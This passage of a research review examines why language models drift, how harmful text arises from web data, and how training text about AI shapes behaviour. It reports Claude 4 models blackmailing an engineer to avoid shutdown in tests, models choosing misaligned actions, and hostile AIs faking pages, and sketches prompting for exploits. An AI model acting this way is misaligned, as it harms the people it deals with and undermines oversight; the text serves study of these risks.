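Plain sampling instead produced a story that soon became incoherent, with the unicorns turning into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman attributed this to the model giving too much total probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. His remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one.

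In the recipe example, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes all thousand wrong words and leaves flour at 0.56, sugar at 0.33 and water at 0.11, much closer to the true frequencies. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens, and with k = 40 it would have kept 37 of the wrong words. With nucleus sampling, however, the program can never write a word outside the chosen set, even one that a person would occasionally use there.

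### Drift when a model reads its own output

Researchers can see how errors affect a long document by measuring the model's entropy at each step. A perfect model would be about as uncertain about its own text as about human text, so its entropy should match its loss on human writing throughout. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of GPT-2 and an older type of network rose as the generated text got longer.

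Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether this still happens in larger models. They used four families of models, mostly base models, with between about half a billion and 70 billion weights. Each model continued short, human-written openings from Wikipedia articles, amateur stories and solutions to programming problems, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples for each test.

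As the text went on, the loss on human text stayed roughly level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. For Wikipedia articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between entropy and loss to a power of model size, and the exponent for these texts was around −0.05. Even with an exponent of −0.10, they note, making the gap ten times smaller would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. For code, the exponent was around −0.3, so the same improvement would take about 2,000 times as much data, which is a large but conceivable increase.

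They explain the difference with a simplified model, in which the text derails once the network produces a token that it saw only once in training. Suppose the frequency of a token is proportional to 1/rank^α, where the commonest token has rank 1. With m training examples, the chance of producing a token seen only once is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For the prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger corpus always contains new rare items. For the code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. These predictions are close to the measurements, though Cao and colleagues say that establishing the connection would take more datasets.

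If the KL divergence is ε, the entropy at step t can differ from the loss by as much as ε + √(εt). For an ε of 0.01 nats, this limit is 0.11 nats at the first token and about 3.2 nats at the thousandth. This is another worst case, but unlike the bound on δ, it concerns a gap that researchers can measure, and the measured gap does grow.

Most systems that people use don't ramble like this, because developers reduce the entropy in other ways, such as discarding unlikely tokens or fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Both methods raise the loss on human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models now have too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that entropy can in principle be corrected without raising the loss, but doing so requires accurate predictions of how uncertain the text will later become, and they consider it impractical.

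This is fairly good evidence against the sceptic's claim, taken literally. A long document from plain sampling has different statistics from human writing, and using a bigger model doesn't reliably fix that. It is much weaker evidence of danger. Rising entropy usually means that the text is becoming incoherent, and working malicious code requires hundreds of tokens to fit together, so this drift should make long dangerous artefacts less likely. However, the entropy figure is an average over thousands of samples and doesn't show what the text is about, so a few documents that drifted into coherent, harmful content would barely change it.

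### Whether errors compound exponentially

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2023 that errors doom this whole way of producing text. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is

(1 − e)^n

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1% error rate per token, which leaves a 37% chance of a correct answer after 100 tokens and about a 0.00004 chance after 1,000. The second figure is almost the same as exp(−10), the share of good documents in the worst case for a model with 0.01 avoidable nats per token. The two agree because LeCun's formula treats the worst case as the normal one, in which every error permanently ruins the answer and errors never become less frequent.

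Arbuzov and colleagues doubt that tokens are so alike. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. The others follow from grammar and nearby words, and tend to get easier as the text goes on. They propose separate error rates for k key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the model gets all the others right, the probability of a correct answer is 0.4, compared with 0.00004 if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the probability still falls exponentially as the text grows, though more slowly. The much gentler decline that Arbuzov and colleagues predict depends on their hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They describe their account as a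 synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

LeCun's formula also doesn't allow for corrections, and neither does some recent theory. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an earlier error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise treats an early mistake as irreversible. But later tokens can correct an error even though the sampling program doesn't delete it. If a recipe reads "two cups of salt, sorry, sugar", a reader can still follow it correctly. Arbuzov and colleagues say that current models routinely correct themselves.

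For some tasks, though, LeCun's formula is too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single right answer at each step, and accuracy fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent. The study fitted an error rate that grows by a constant factor with each step, and found factors between 1.003 and 1.10. Over 100 steps, the lower factor increases the error rate by about a third. The higher factor would multiply it by nearly 14,000, so in practice accuracy collapses long before then.

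*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, in which mistakes that remain in the input make further mistakes more likely. If each earlier mistake adds to the risk in proportion to a constant c, and all steps are equally hard to begin with, the probability of failure at step t is approximately

q (1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the failure rate without earlier mistakes. The paper presents this as an intuition and doesn't fit c or q to data.

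So errors can accumulate faster or more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, depending on the task and on whether the text allows for corrections. The definition of an error also matters. LeCun's argument is about correct answers, while the sceptic's claim is about ordinary ones, and many web pages contain mistakes. For example, a history essay that gets one date wrong and builds on it for three paragraphs may be worthless, but it would still be ordinary web text.

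Accumulating errors provide some protection against dangerous artefacts, because a program with one wrong character may not run. This protection is weakest when the artefact is short. Even by LeCun's formula, a 50-token script with a 1% error rate per token would be correct about 60% of the time, and a user could generate it again if it failed.

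## Harmful text that is ordinary web text

A model that predicted web text perfectly would still write threats, fake cures and leaked phone numbers as often as people put them on the web. The sceptic can accept this, having claimed only that such text would be unsurprising. That claim does not establish how much harmful text a base model writes, or whether developers can reduce the amount by changing the corpus.

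### How much there is

Early measurements focused on toxicity, which includes insults, profanity and threats. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from English web text, and found that models could produce toxic text even after openings that looked harmless.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, measured how toxic a small base model's text is when it writes without a prompt. The model had 124 million weights and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They sampled 4,096 short texts and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each was toxic, which averaged 0.0141. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, about 14 texts in a thousand were toxic, and a service that wrote ten million such texts a day would write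 about 141,000 toxic ones. Korbak and colleagues used nucleus sampling and a temperature of 0.7, so the rate under plain sampling could be different.

In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed more than 250 studies of English models, mostly without further training after pretraining. They found that the models were prone to factual errors, social biases and repeating memorised text, and that slightly rewording a prompt could lead to false or offensive output. They attribute many of these weaknesses to patterns that the models apply too widely or too narrowly, so not every false statement is a copy of somebody's mistake.

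Hazardous technical material is harder to count. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) searched a large web corpus and found that 8.42% of documents contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The search matched only vocabulary, so it could easily flag a page of advice on avoiding infection. On a smaller corpus of higher-quality text, the list flagged 9.36% of documents, and a classifier that took meaning into account cleared almost half of those, leaving 4.96% of the corpus. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so even 4.96% is probably far above the share of text that would help anyone do harm.

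### One document in a million

How far conditioning can raise a low rate depends on how strongly the opening points to harmful text. Suppose that one web document in a million is a ransom note, and that somebody gives a base model the opening "We have your cat." Suppose also that one ransom note in a hundred begins this way, but only one in a hundred million other documents. The opening is then a million times likelier in a ransom note than elsewhere. By Bayes' theorem,

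odds after the opening = odds before × P(opening | ransom note) / P(opening | other document)

The opening raises the odds that the document is a ransom note from about one in a million to about even. The document is now about as likely to be a ransom note as to be something else, such as a children's story about a missing cat.

| How many times likelier the opening is in a ransom note | Probability that the document is a ransom note |
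|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.99 |

A short opening can raise the odds that a text is a ransom note by a factor of a million. If each of twenty tokens is twice as likely in a ransom note as elsewhere, given the tokens before it, the factor is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. Ten tokens that are each four times as likely give the same result.

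Openings like this must be rare on the web. If more than two documents in a million had openings that made a ransom note at least 50% likely, at least half of those documents would be ransom notes, and ransom notes would make up more than one in a million documents. Someone who types openings as often as they occur on the web will therefore hardly ever see a ransom note, but someone who wants one can write an opening that makes it likely.

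Users can also make bad output more likely by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to continue with low-quality code, even if the user wanted good code. This is a correct prediction, because bad code is usually followed by more bad code.

The calculation gives the odds of getting a certain kind of document, but the text in it may not work. If most web pages that are supposed to contain a working virus contain a broken one, an accurate predictor will usually write a broken one too.

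### Labelling the bad text

Developers can use the same arithmetic to make harmful text rarer. Korbak and colleagues compared several ways to do this, and conditional training worked best overall. They scored every sentence in the corpus with the toxicity classifier and put a special token before each one as a label, meaning roughly "good" or "bad". The network then learned to predict the labelled text in the usual way. To generate text, the program started with the "good" label, so the network predicted what would follow that label.

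The average toxicity score fell by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The improvement also held when another procedure was used to search for prompts that bring out toxic text. The model did about as well on standard language tasks as one with ordinary training. Adding the labels only in a later fine-tuning stage worked much less well, even when that stage covered 1.6 billion tokens.

The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the figures don't show whether people would have noticed the same improvement. The toxic text was also still in the corpus, and the network learned to predict it after the "bad" label, so anyone who could supply that label would presumably get a lot of toxic text. Korbak and colleagues kept this text because earlier work had found that removing all undesirable text badly damaged a model's abilities.

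### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues removed text only on a narrow subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with the documents their filters had flagged and some without. They replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

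To measure how much knowledge the filtering had removed, the researchers used questions on biology that is relevant to biological threats but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model answered about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. The filtered models did worse, and when they had to complete an answer without a list of options, they did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language.

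The ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on biothreat-related papers, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of these safeguards scrambles the network's internal activity when it detects the forbidden subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it but made no difference to the filtered models.

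This is good evidence on one worry about accurate predictors, that a network might infer dangerous material from the harmless text around it. Models of this size didn't reconstruct the missing facts from the rest of biology. A much larger model might, and multiple-choice questions about proxy subjects can't show whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they performed well on a test of 1,000 questions that came with the relevant scientific abstract. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore look up much of what the filter removed. Combining filtering with the scrambling method helped against this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

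Filtering seems to work less well for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text with toxic and other harmful material removed. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of examples could also bring out harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for tendencies. A fact about a pathogen is precise and appears in few documents, so a network that never sees those documents can't state it. But a network can put together an insult from ordinary words without any special information.

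Korbak and colleagues found that filtering did reduce toxic output. The two results are compatible, because a model that rarely writes insults by default may still start to after a little encouragement.

Filtering also withholds the knowledge from people with a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine researchers. In July 2026, Anthropic described an alternative that confines knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses to separate modules of the network, which an operator can switch on or off.

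### Stories about hostile AI

Some text is harmless to human readers but could still affect a model. Developers often begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an AI assistant". The right prediction is then whatever usually follows on the web when an AI speaks or acts, and much of that writing is science fiction about machines that turn on people. Research papers and blog posts also describe in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that models learn from such text how to expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way themselves.

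A blackmail letter in a thriller is ordinary text, and a model can write one without having a goal. But if a program connects the model to an email account, the same letter could reach a real person.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different corpora. The baseline model trained on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary web text. For the second model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly non-human minds from fiction, such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the text. The other two models trained on the ordinary corpus plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs that behaved badly in difficult situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well.

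They then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues had written the artificial documents to match one set of questions, which was based on articles. No documents matched the second set, which was based on textbooks. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against the developers' intentions.

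| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question offered two options, shown in both orders, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text scored close to that, at 45%, which could mean either that it had hardly any preference or that it had strong preferences that varied between questions. Adding more stories of bad behaviour raised the score by only six points on the questions the stories matched and had no effect on the others.

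Removing AI discussion lowered the figure by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which is the stronger evidence for harm from existing text. But the filter removed neutral and friendly discussion as well as hostile stories, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The clearest result in the table is that stories of good behaviour helped a lot, including on questions for which nobody had written matching documents. These stories often described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it chose the good one.

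Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good behaviour. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the stories of bad behaviour only near the end of base-model training, some of the harm survived the later training.

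These models were small, each corpus had one training run, and the models answered multiple-choice questions rather than taking actions. The model trained on the good stories also lost about four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

### Whether the effect lasts

Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, an AI with access to company email finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training was mostly chat and included almost no examples of an AI using tools. In the unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its earlier training had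 led it to expect of an AI. They think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

Evidence for this comes from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AIs in general.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well, together with documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefit of the documents about principles persisted after reinforcement learning. These results show that new stories can improve a model's behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a comparable model without science fiction,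 so the claim that older stories caused the bad behaviour remains a plausible guess.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment by Tice and colleagues and got less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

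On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two models with extra documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On one test, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

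OpenAI hypothesises that stories of good and bad AI behaviour may both have made AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject in the model, which could help it pick up desirable behaviour during later training. If the stories had instead taught the model which kind of AI to be, the two kinds should have had opposite effects.

The disagreement with Kutasov and colleagues may come from the later training. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents also differed, because Kutasov and colleagues explained principles and reasons at length, while OpenAI reused the fictional scenarios. Anthropic has since reported another success with documents about principles. Training on documents about a model's intended behaviour before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone at every dataset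 size it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training overrides what a model has read. They used an invented world instead of stories about hostile AI, so that ordinary training text could not interfere. In it, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter.

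When the two later led to different choices, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It retained its knowledge of the rules, and its answers in conversation stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

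Most of these results come from a single training run, and assigning ships is very different from blackmail. But they suggest that what a model reads about AI has most influence where later training doesn't settle the right behaviour, and that a few clear examples can outweigh what it has read. In another version of the experiment, a different model trained on the charter went through reinforcement learning in which it reasoned before answering. It often used the charter's ideas to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the rules word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

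## Prompts for texts that no human has written

Filters and labels change how readily a model reproduces material that somebody has already written. But a dangerous text, such as code that exploits a security flaw nobody has found yet, might not exist anywhere on the web. A base model would write such a text only if it could work the text out and also predicted that it comes after the prompt.

A network can meet either condition without the other. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers, for example, but it often needed a prompt that began with a few sums and their correct answers. The ability was already in the weights, and the worked sums made a correct answer the likely continuation. Conversely, a network might confidently predict that a proof comes next without being able to prove anything, in which case it would write something that only looks like a proof.

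### Whether predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training a network to predict human text does not limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. He imagined a list on the web in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the list picked two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiplied them. A predictor reads the line from left to right, so it sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors.

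Finding the prime factors lowers the loss considerably. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a network that can't factor might give each a probability of 1/21, for a loss of 3.0 nats on the first prime. For a network that can factor, only the order of the two primes is uncertain, so its loss is 0.7 nats. With ten-digit primes, of which there are about 404 million, the loss rises to 19.8 nats without factoring but stays at 0.7 with it. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that the loss can keep falling as the network gains abilities that the list's author never needed, though he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

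More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper's results section report what their instruments showed, but a predictor that has read only the methods section would have to know how the experiment turned out. Reporters describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may also spend days on a paragraph, while the network has a fixed amount of computation for each token. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same argument against the idea that a predictor can't become more capable than the smartest authors it learns from.

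Yudkowsky went further and concluded that networks which succeed at this task probably won't think as people do, because the task is different from, and harder than, being human. Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that a predictor could eventually become much smarter than a person. But he pointed out that the loss doesn't determine how the network does its most useful thinking. It might reason to predict what a person would write, or it might reach its conclusions by predicting a person's reasoning.

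Christiano suggested comparing a prompt that asks directly how a news story will end with one that asks for a person's step-by-step thoughts about the ending. If the second prompt produces better forecasts, part of the network's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought that each prompt would do better in some ways, but that copying human steps was generally the more useful way to apply these models. If that is right, a model working on a new artefact would tend to do better when it writes out intermediate steps, which a reader could at least inspect.

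He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction means much for a network that is far from perfect. He compared prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games is unremarkable because random moves would do as well.

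Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argued that a hard task does not imply an inhuman mind, because human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that task has no upper limit either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel using predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience, and calls it very close but not exact. Kulveit thought the important differences were in the data, the system's design and the limits on its resources. For a network with limited resources, the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes might be to reproduce the process that causes them. Random mistakes would be as hard to predict as lottery numbers.

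Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained, fairly it seems, that its title describes what the networks are, while its argument covers only what they train on. The narrower claim, that the prediction task still rewards improvement beyond human ability, held up well, and Kulveit accepted it. It removes one reason to think a base model could never work out a new artefact. It doesn't show that any real network can, or that a network with that ability would write the artefact down.

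### Chess records

Chess helps show how a prompt might draw out more ability than the authors of the training text had. In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced model trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. That model would learn how people play, including the best players, and titotal expected a dedicated chess program such as Stockfish to easily beat it.

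Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can begin with the statement that White wins, and a good enough predictor should then choose White's moves accordingly. By Bayes' theorem,

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose strong players choose an obvious move 90% of the time and a brilliant one 10% of the time. Against an equal opponent, White wins half the games after the obvious move and 90% after the brilliant one. Announcing a win for White raises the probability of the brilliant move from 10% to only 17%, because most wins still follow the obvious move.

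If the prompt also names an almost unbeatable opponent, against whom White wins 0.1% of games after the obvious move and 10% after the brilliant one, the probability of the brilliant move rises to 92%. So the prompt draws out the most ability when it describes a result that people hardly ever achieve. The calculation works only if the network can tell which moves win, and if the brilliant move already had some probability. Titotal accepted that a future model might beat the best human this way, but thought it would still be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have.

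A predictor can also outplay its sources by averaging out their mistakes. If 60% of players find the right move in a position and the rest choose various wrong ones, a program that always picks the most likely move will play the right one every time. This may be why the weaker versions of Maia, a family of networks trained on games by players of a given rating, reportedly play better than those players.

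### The fusion generator

Most dangerous or valuable inventions have no records of success for a model to learn from. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what prompt would get a model to explain how to build a cheap fusion power generator. He considered a prompt good if human writing that began with it would probably contain what the user wants. Such a prompt is hard to find for the fusion generator because texts that claim to contain a workable design are generally written by cranks. An accurate predictor would therefore write a crank's design, even if its weights somehow held enough physics for a real one, and a better predictor would only imitate such texts more closely.

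Wentworth also considered a less direct prompt. It would explain how an electric motor, a radio antenna and a water pump work, each under its own heading, and end with a heading for a fusion generator. The earlier entries suggest an author who understands machines. Wentworth thought this might work, but that the model might equally produce science-fiction jargon, because someone writing such a text today would have no fusion generator design to describe.

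Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, found a similar problem with GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. When they changed the title to present the text as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The new title made a confident claim more likely, but the introduction contained no solution. GPT-3.5 had received further training after learning to predict text, though the researchers thought that the base model also predicted no real solution under the original title.

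In a forum exchange about future versions of GPT-3, one participant argued that simply asking for a new software exploit would fail, because people who see a very hard question online mostly avoid it or answer it incorrectly. A user could instead present the request as part of a paper by expert researchers, but experts would probably not publish a dangerous exploit, so the model might well avoid the request again. The participant still thought trial and error could eventually work.

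Trial and error is much more practical with code than with fusion power stations, because a computer can test code automatically. If one sample in 10,000 works, the user needs 10,000 samples on average, and a program can test them overnight. With the same success rate for power station designs, the user would have to build 10,000 power stations on average, which is impractical.

A prompt can also show work in progress instead of announcing a result. If a half-finished program is correct so far, its author is probably competent, so the most likely next line is also correct, even if the complete program doesn't exist on the web. The model's tendency to write crankery therefore gives less protection against short pieces of harmful code than against a grand invention. The model is limited mainly by its ability to work out the next line.

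### A paper from 2060

Suppose a user tries to avoid crank writing by inventing a better source. They prompt the model with the first page of a physics paper dated 2060, with a journal name, a long list of citations and the title "Twenty Years of Compact Fusion Generators".

Hubinger and colleagues compare a training corpus to the pictures from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process that leads from events in the world to web pages, and from web pages to the text that developers collect and filter. An ideal predictor works backwards from an opening to the situation that most likely produced it, then forwards to the rest of the page. The date in the prompt doesn't put the predictor in 2060. It is only evidence about where a page with this opening might have come from, and there are several possibilities:

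| Possible author | Likely continuation |
|---|---|
| A novelist writing today | Invented jargon and perhaps a plot |
| A crank writing today | Confident claims and no working design |
| Somebody writing a prompt for a language model | A longer prompt |
| A physicist in 2060 | A real design, as far as the network can work one out |
| An AI in 2060 | Whatever the network expects such an AI to write |

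The corpus contains no pages from after the developers collected it, so a text dated 2060 is unlikely to be the work of a real physicist in that year, unless the network's predictions account for pages added later. Hubinger and colleagues guess that current models mostly don't account for them, and instead predict what somebody today would write under a future date. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when the prompt set the text in the future. An earlier version often labeled news articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates.

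This evidence is rather weak. The model could treat the same article as fake when it was dated 2050 but as genuine again when it was dated 2100. It also treated reports of snow in New York in July as genuine, along with reports of midterm elections in years that have none. Hubinger and colleagues say they only weakly believe that the model treats future text as fiction.

Developers could probably make future dates more meaningful. They could train the network on texts in order of date, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text, although most of the gaps in time would be short. They could also label every text with its date and web address, so that a user could request a page dated 2060 from a reliable site. But a label is only more text, and the network might treat it as possibly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers never mislabel their training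 text.

Accurate extrapolation would also cause a problem, which Wentworth illustrated with a prompt for one of his own posts from 2050. If the network extrapolates too little, the post will contain the ideas he already has. But if it extrapolates very well, and a hostile AI is going to take over before 2050, the network will predict what that AI would publish under his name.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

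An impressive text is increasingly likely to come from a machine. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional humans but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if a prompt announces a victory over an almost unbeatable chess program, the winner was probably another program.

GPT-3.5 provided a small example of this kind of inference. It wrote a bland article under the heading "The future of AI". When the researchers added the words "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading instead, it named a person called Sophia. The model may have recognised the article as typical machine writing, or it may have learned that this kind of credit appears at the end only in articles written by machines.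 This model too had received further training, which could have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.

A simple calculation shows when the danger would arise. Let a be the probability, according to the network, that a powerful hostile AI already exists and can fake whatever it likes. Let h be the probability that people would produce a page like the one in the prompt without any such AI. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an AI which knew what users would ask for could arrange for almost any page to appear. If a is small, then

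P(AI wrote the page | the page exists) ≈ a / (a + h)

With an a of one in 10,000, the result depends on how hard the page would be for people to write:

| Probability that people would produce the page | Probability that the hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

The more demanding a user's request, the more likely it is that an accurate prediction imitates a hostile AI. The network can imitate such an AI without having read anything by one, as long as it recognises that one could exist. It also doesn't need to be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the network to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

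The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would write this particular page, since a hostile AI could write many other things. If the chance of it writing this page is 1 in 1,000, the last figure in the table falls from 0.99 to 0.09. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a lower chance makes more prompts safe, though it doesn't remove the problem.

It is also unclear how dangerous the resulting text would be. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model writing a story about superintelligent AI would be imitating a human author who has no working plan. That argument doesn't quite apply here, because the network has inferred that a real AI wrote the page. But the text would still be only the network's best guess at what that AI would write. If the network can't design a working fusion generator when predicting a physicist's writing, it can't design one when predicting an AI's writing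 either. A misleading argument is easier to produce than a working machine, so bad advice seems a more realistic danger than a brilliant weapon. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mostly assumes, as a precaution for planning, that reading such text is always fatal.

### Eight remedies

Hubinger and colleagues discuss eight ways for a well-meaning user or developer to avoid predicting a hostile AI, and find problems with all of them. One is to describe a world in which powerful AI is less likely. The prompt might mention a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, or a nuclear war that left enough researchers alive to continue their work. This would make it less plausible that a future AI wrote the text. But it can't reduce the probability that a hostile AI already exists and is faking reports of these events, and each unlikely detail makes an innocent explanation for the text less likely.

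A simpler objection to these prompts is that all the training text comes from our world, where a page about life after a nuclear war is fiction. A prompt can only select among the pages that our world might produce, so a user who wants to know what the surviving researchers would actually discover may get what a novelist imagines they would discover.

The prompt could instead describe a world in which developers build AI safely, so that an AI author would be harmless. To write this prompt, the user needs a good idea of how to build AI safely, and might do better to use that method directly. The user could also ask the model for a suitable prompt. This is a smaller request than asking it to solve the whole problem, so a human could more plausibly have written the answer, but the user still has to decide whether to trust it.

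Developers could also change the training text. Using only text from before powerful AI became likely would give the network less reason to predict an AI author, but it would exclude all the recent material. If they kept that material and a user asked about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the prompt would contradict the training text. Developers could also remove everything written by AIs, so that the network might learn to predict only human authors. This would require a filter that missed almost nothing, and a hostile AI could still get its content into the training text by persuading people to write it.

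Other remedies restrict the output. A user could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but few useful texts take that form. The user could also split a project into many short pieces, each of which a human could more plausibly have written. However, the prompt for one piece couldn't include the results of the previous one, because a year's research that appears overnight looks suspicious. If each piece independently has a probability p of imitating a hostile AI, the user should expect about one such text in every 1/p pieces.

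The last suggestion is to ask for no more than capable people could produce. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach would work only up to a certain level of ability, and developers would need entirely different methods beyond that. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because such a prompt makes an AI author more likely without improving the text.

All these remedies depend on the user's good intentions. Someone who wants a dangerous artefact has no reason to avoid a hostile author, except that the author's text might not work.

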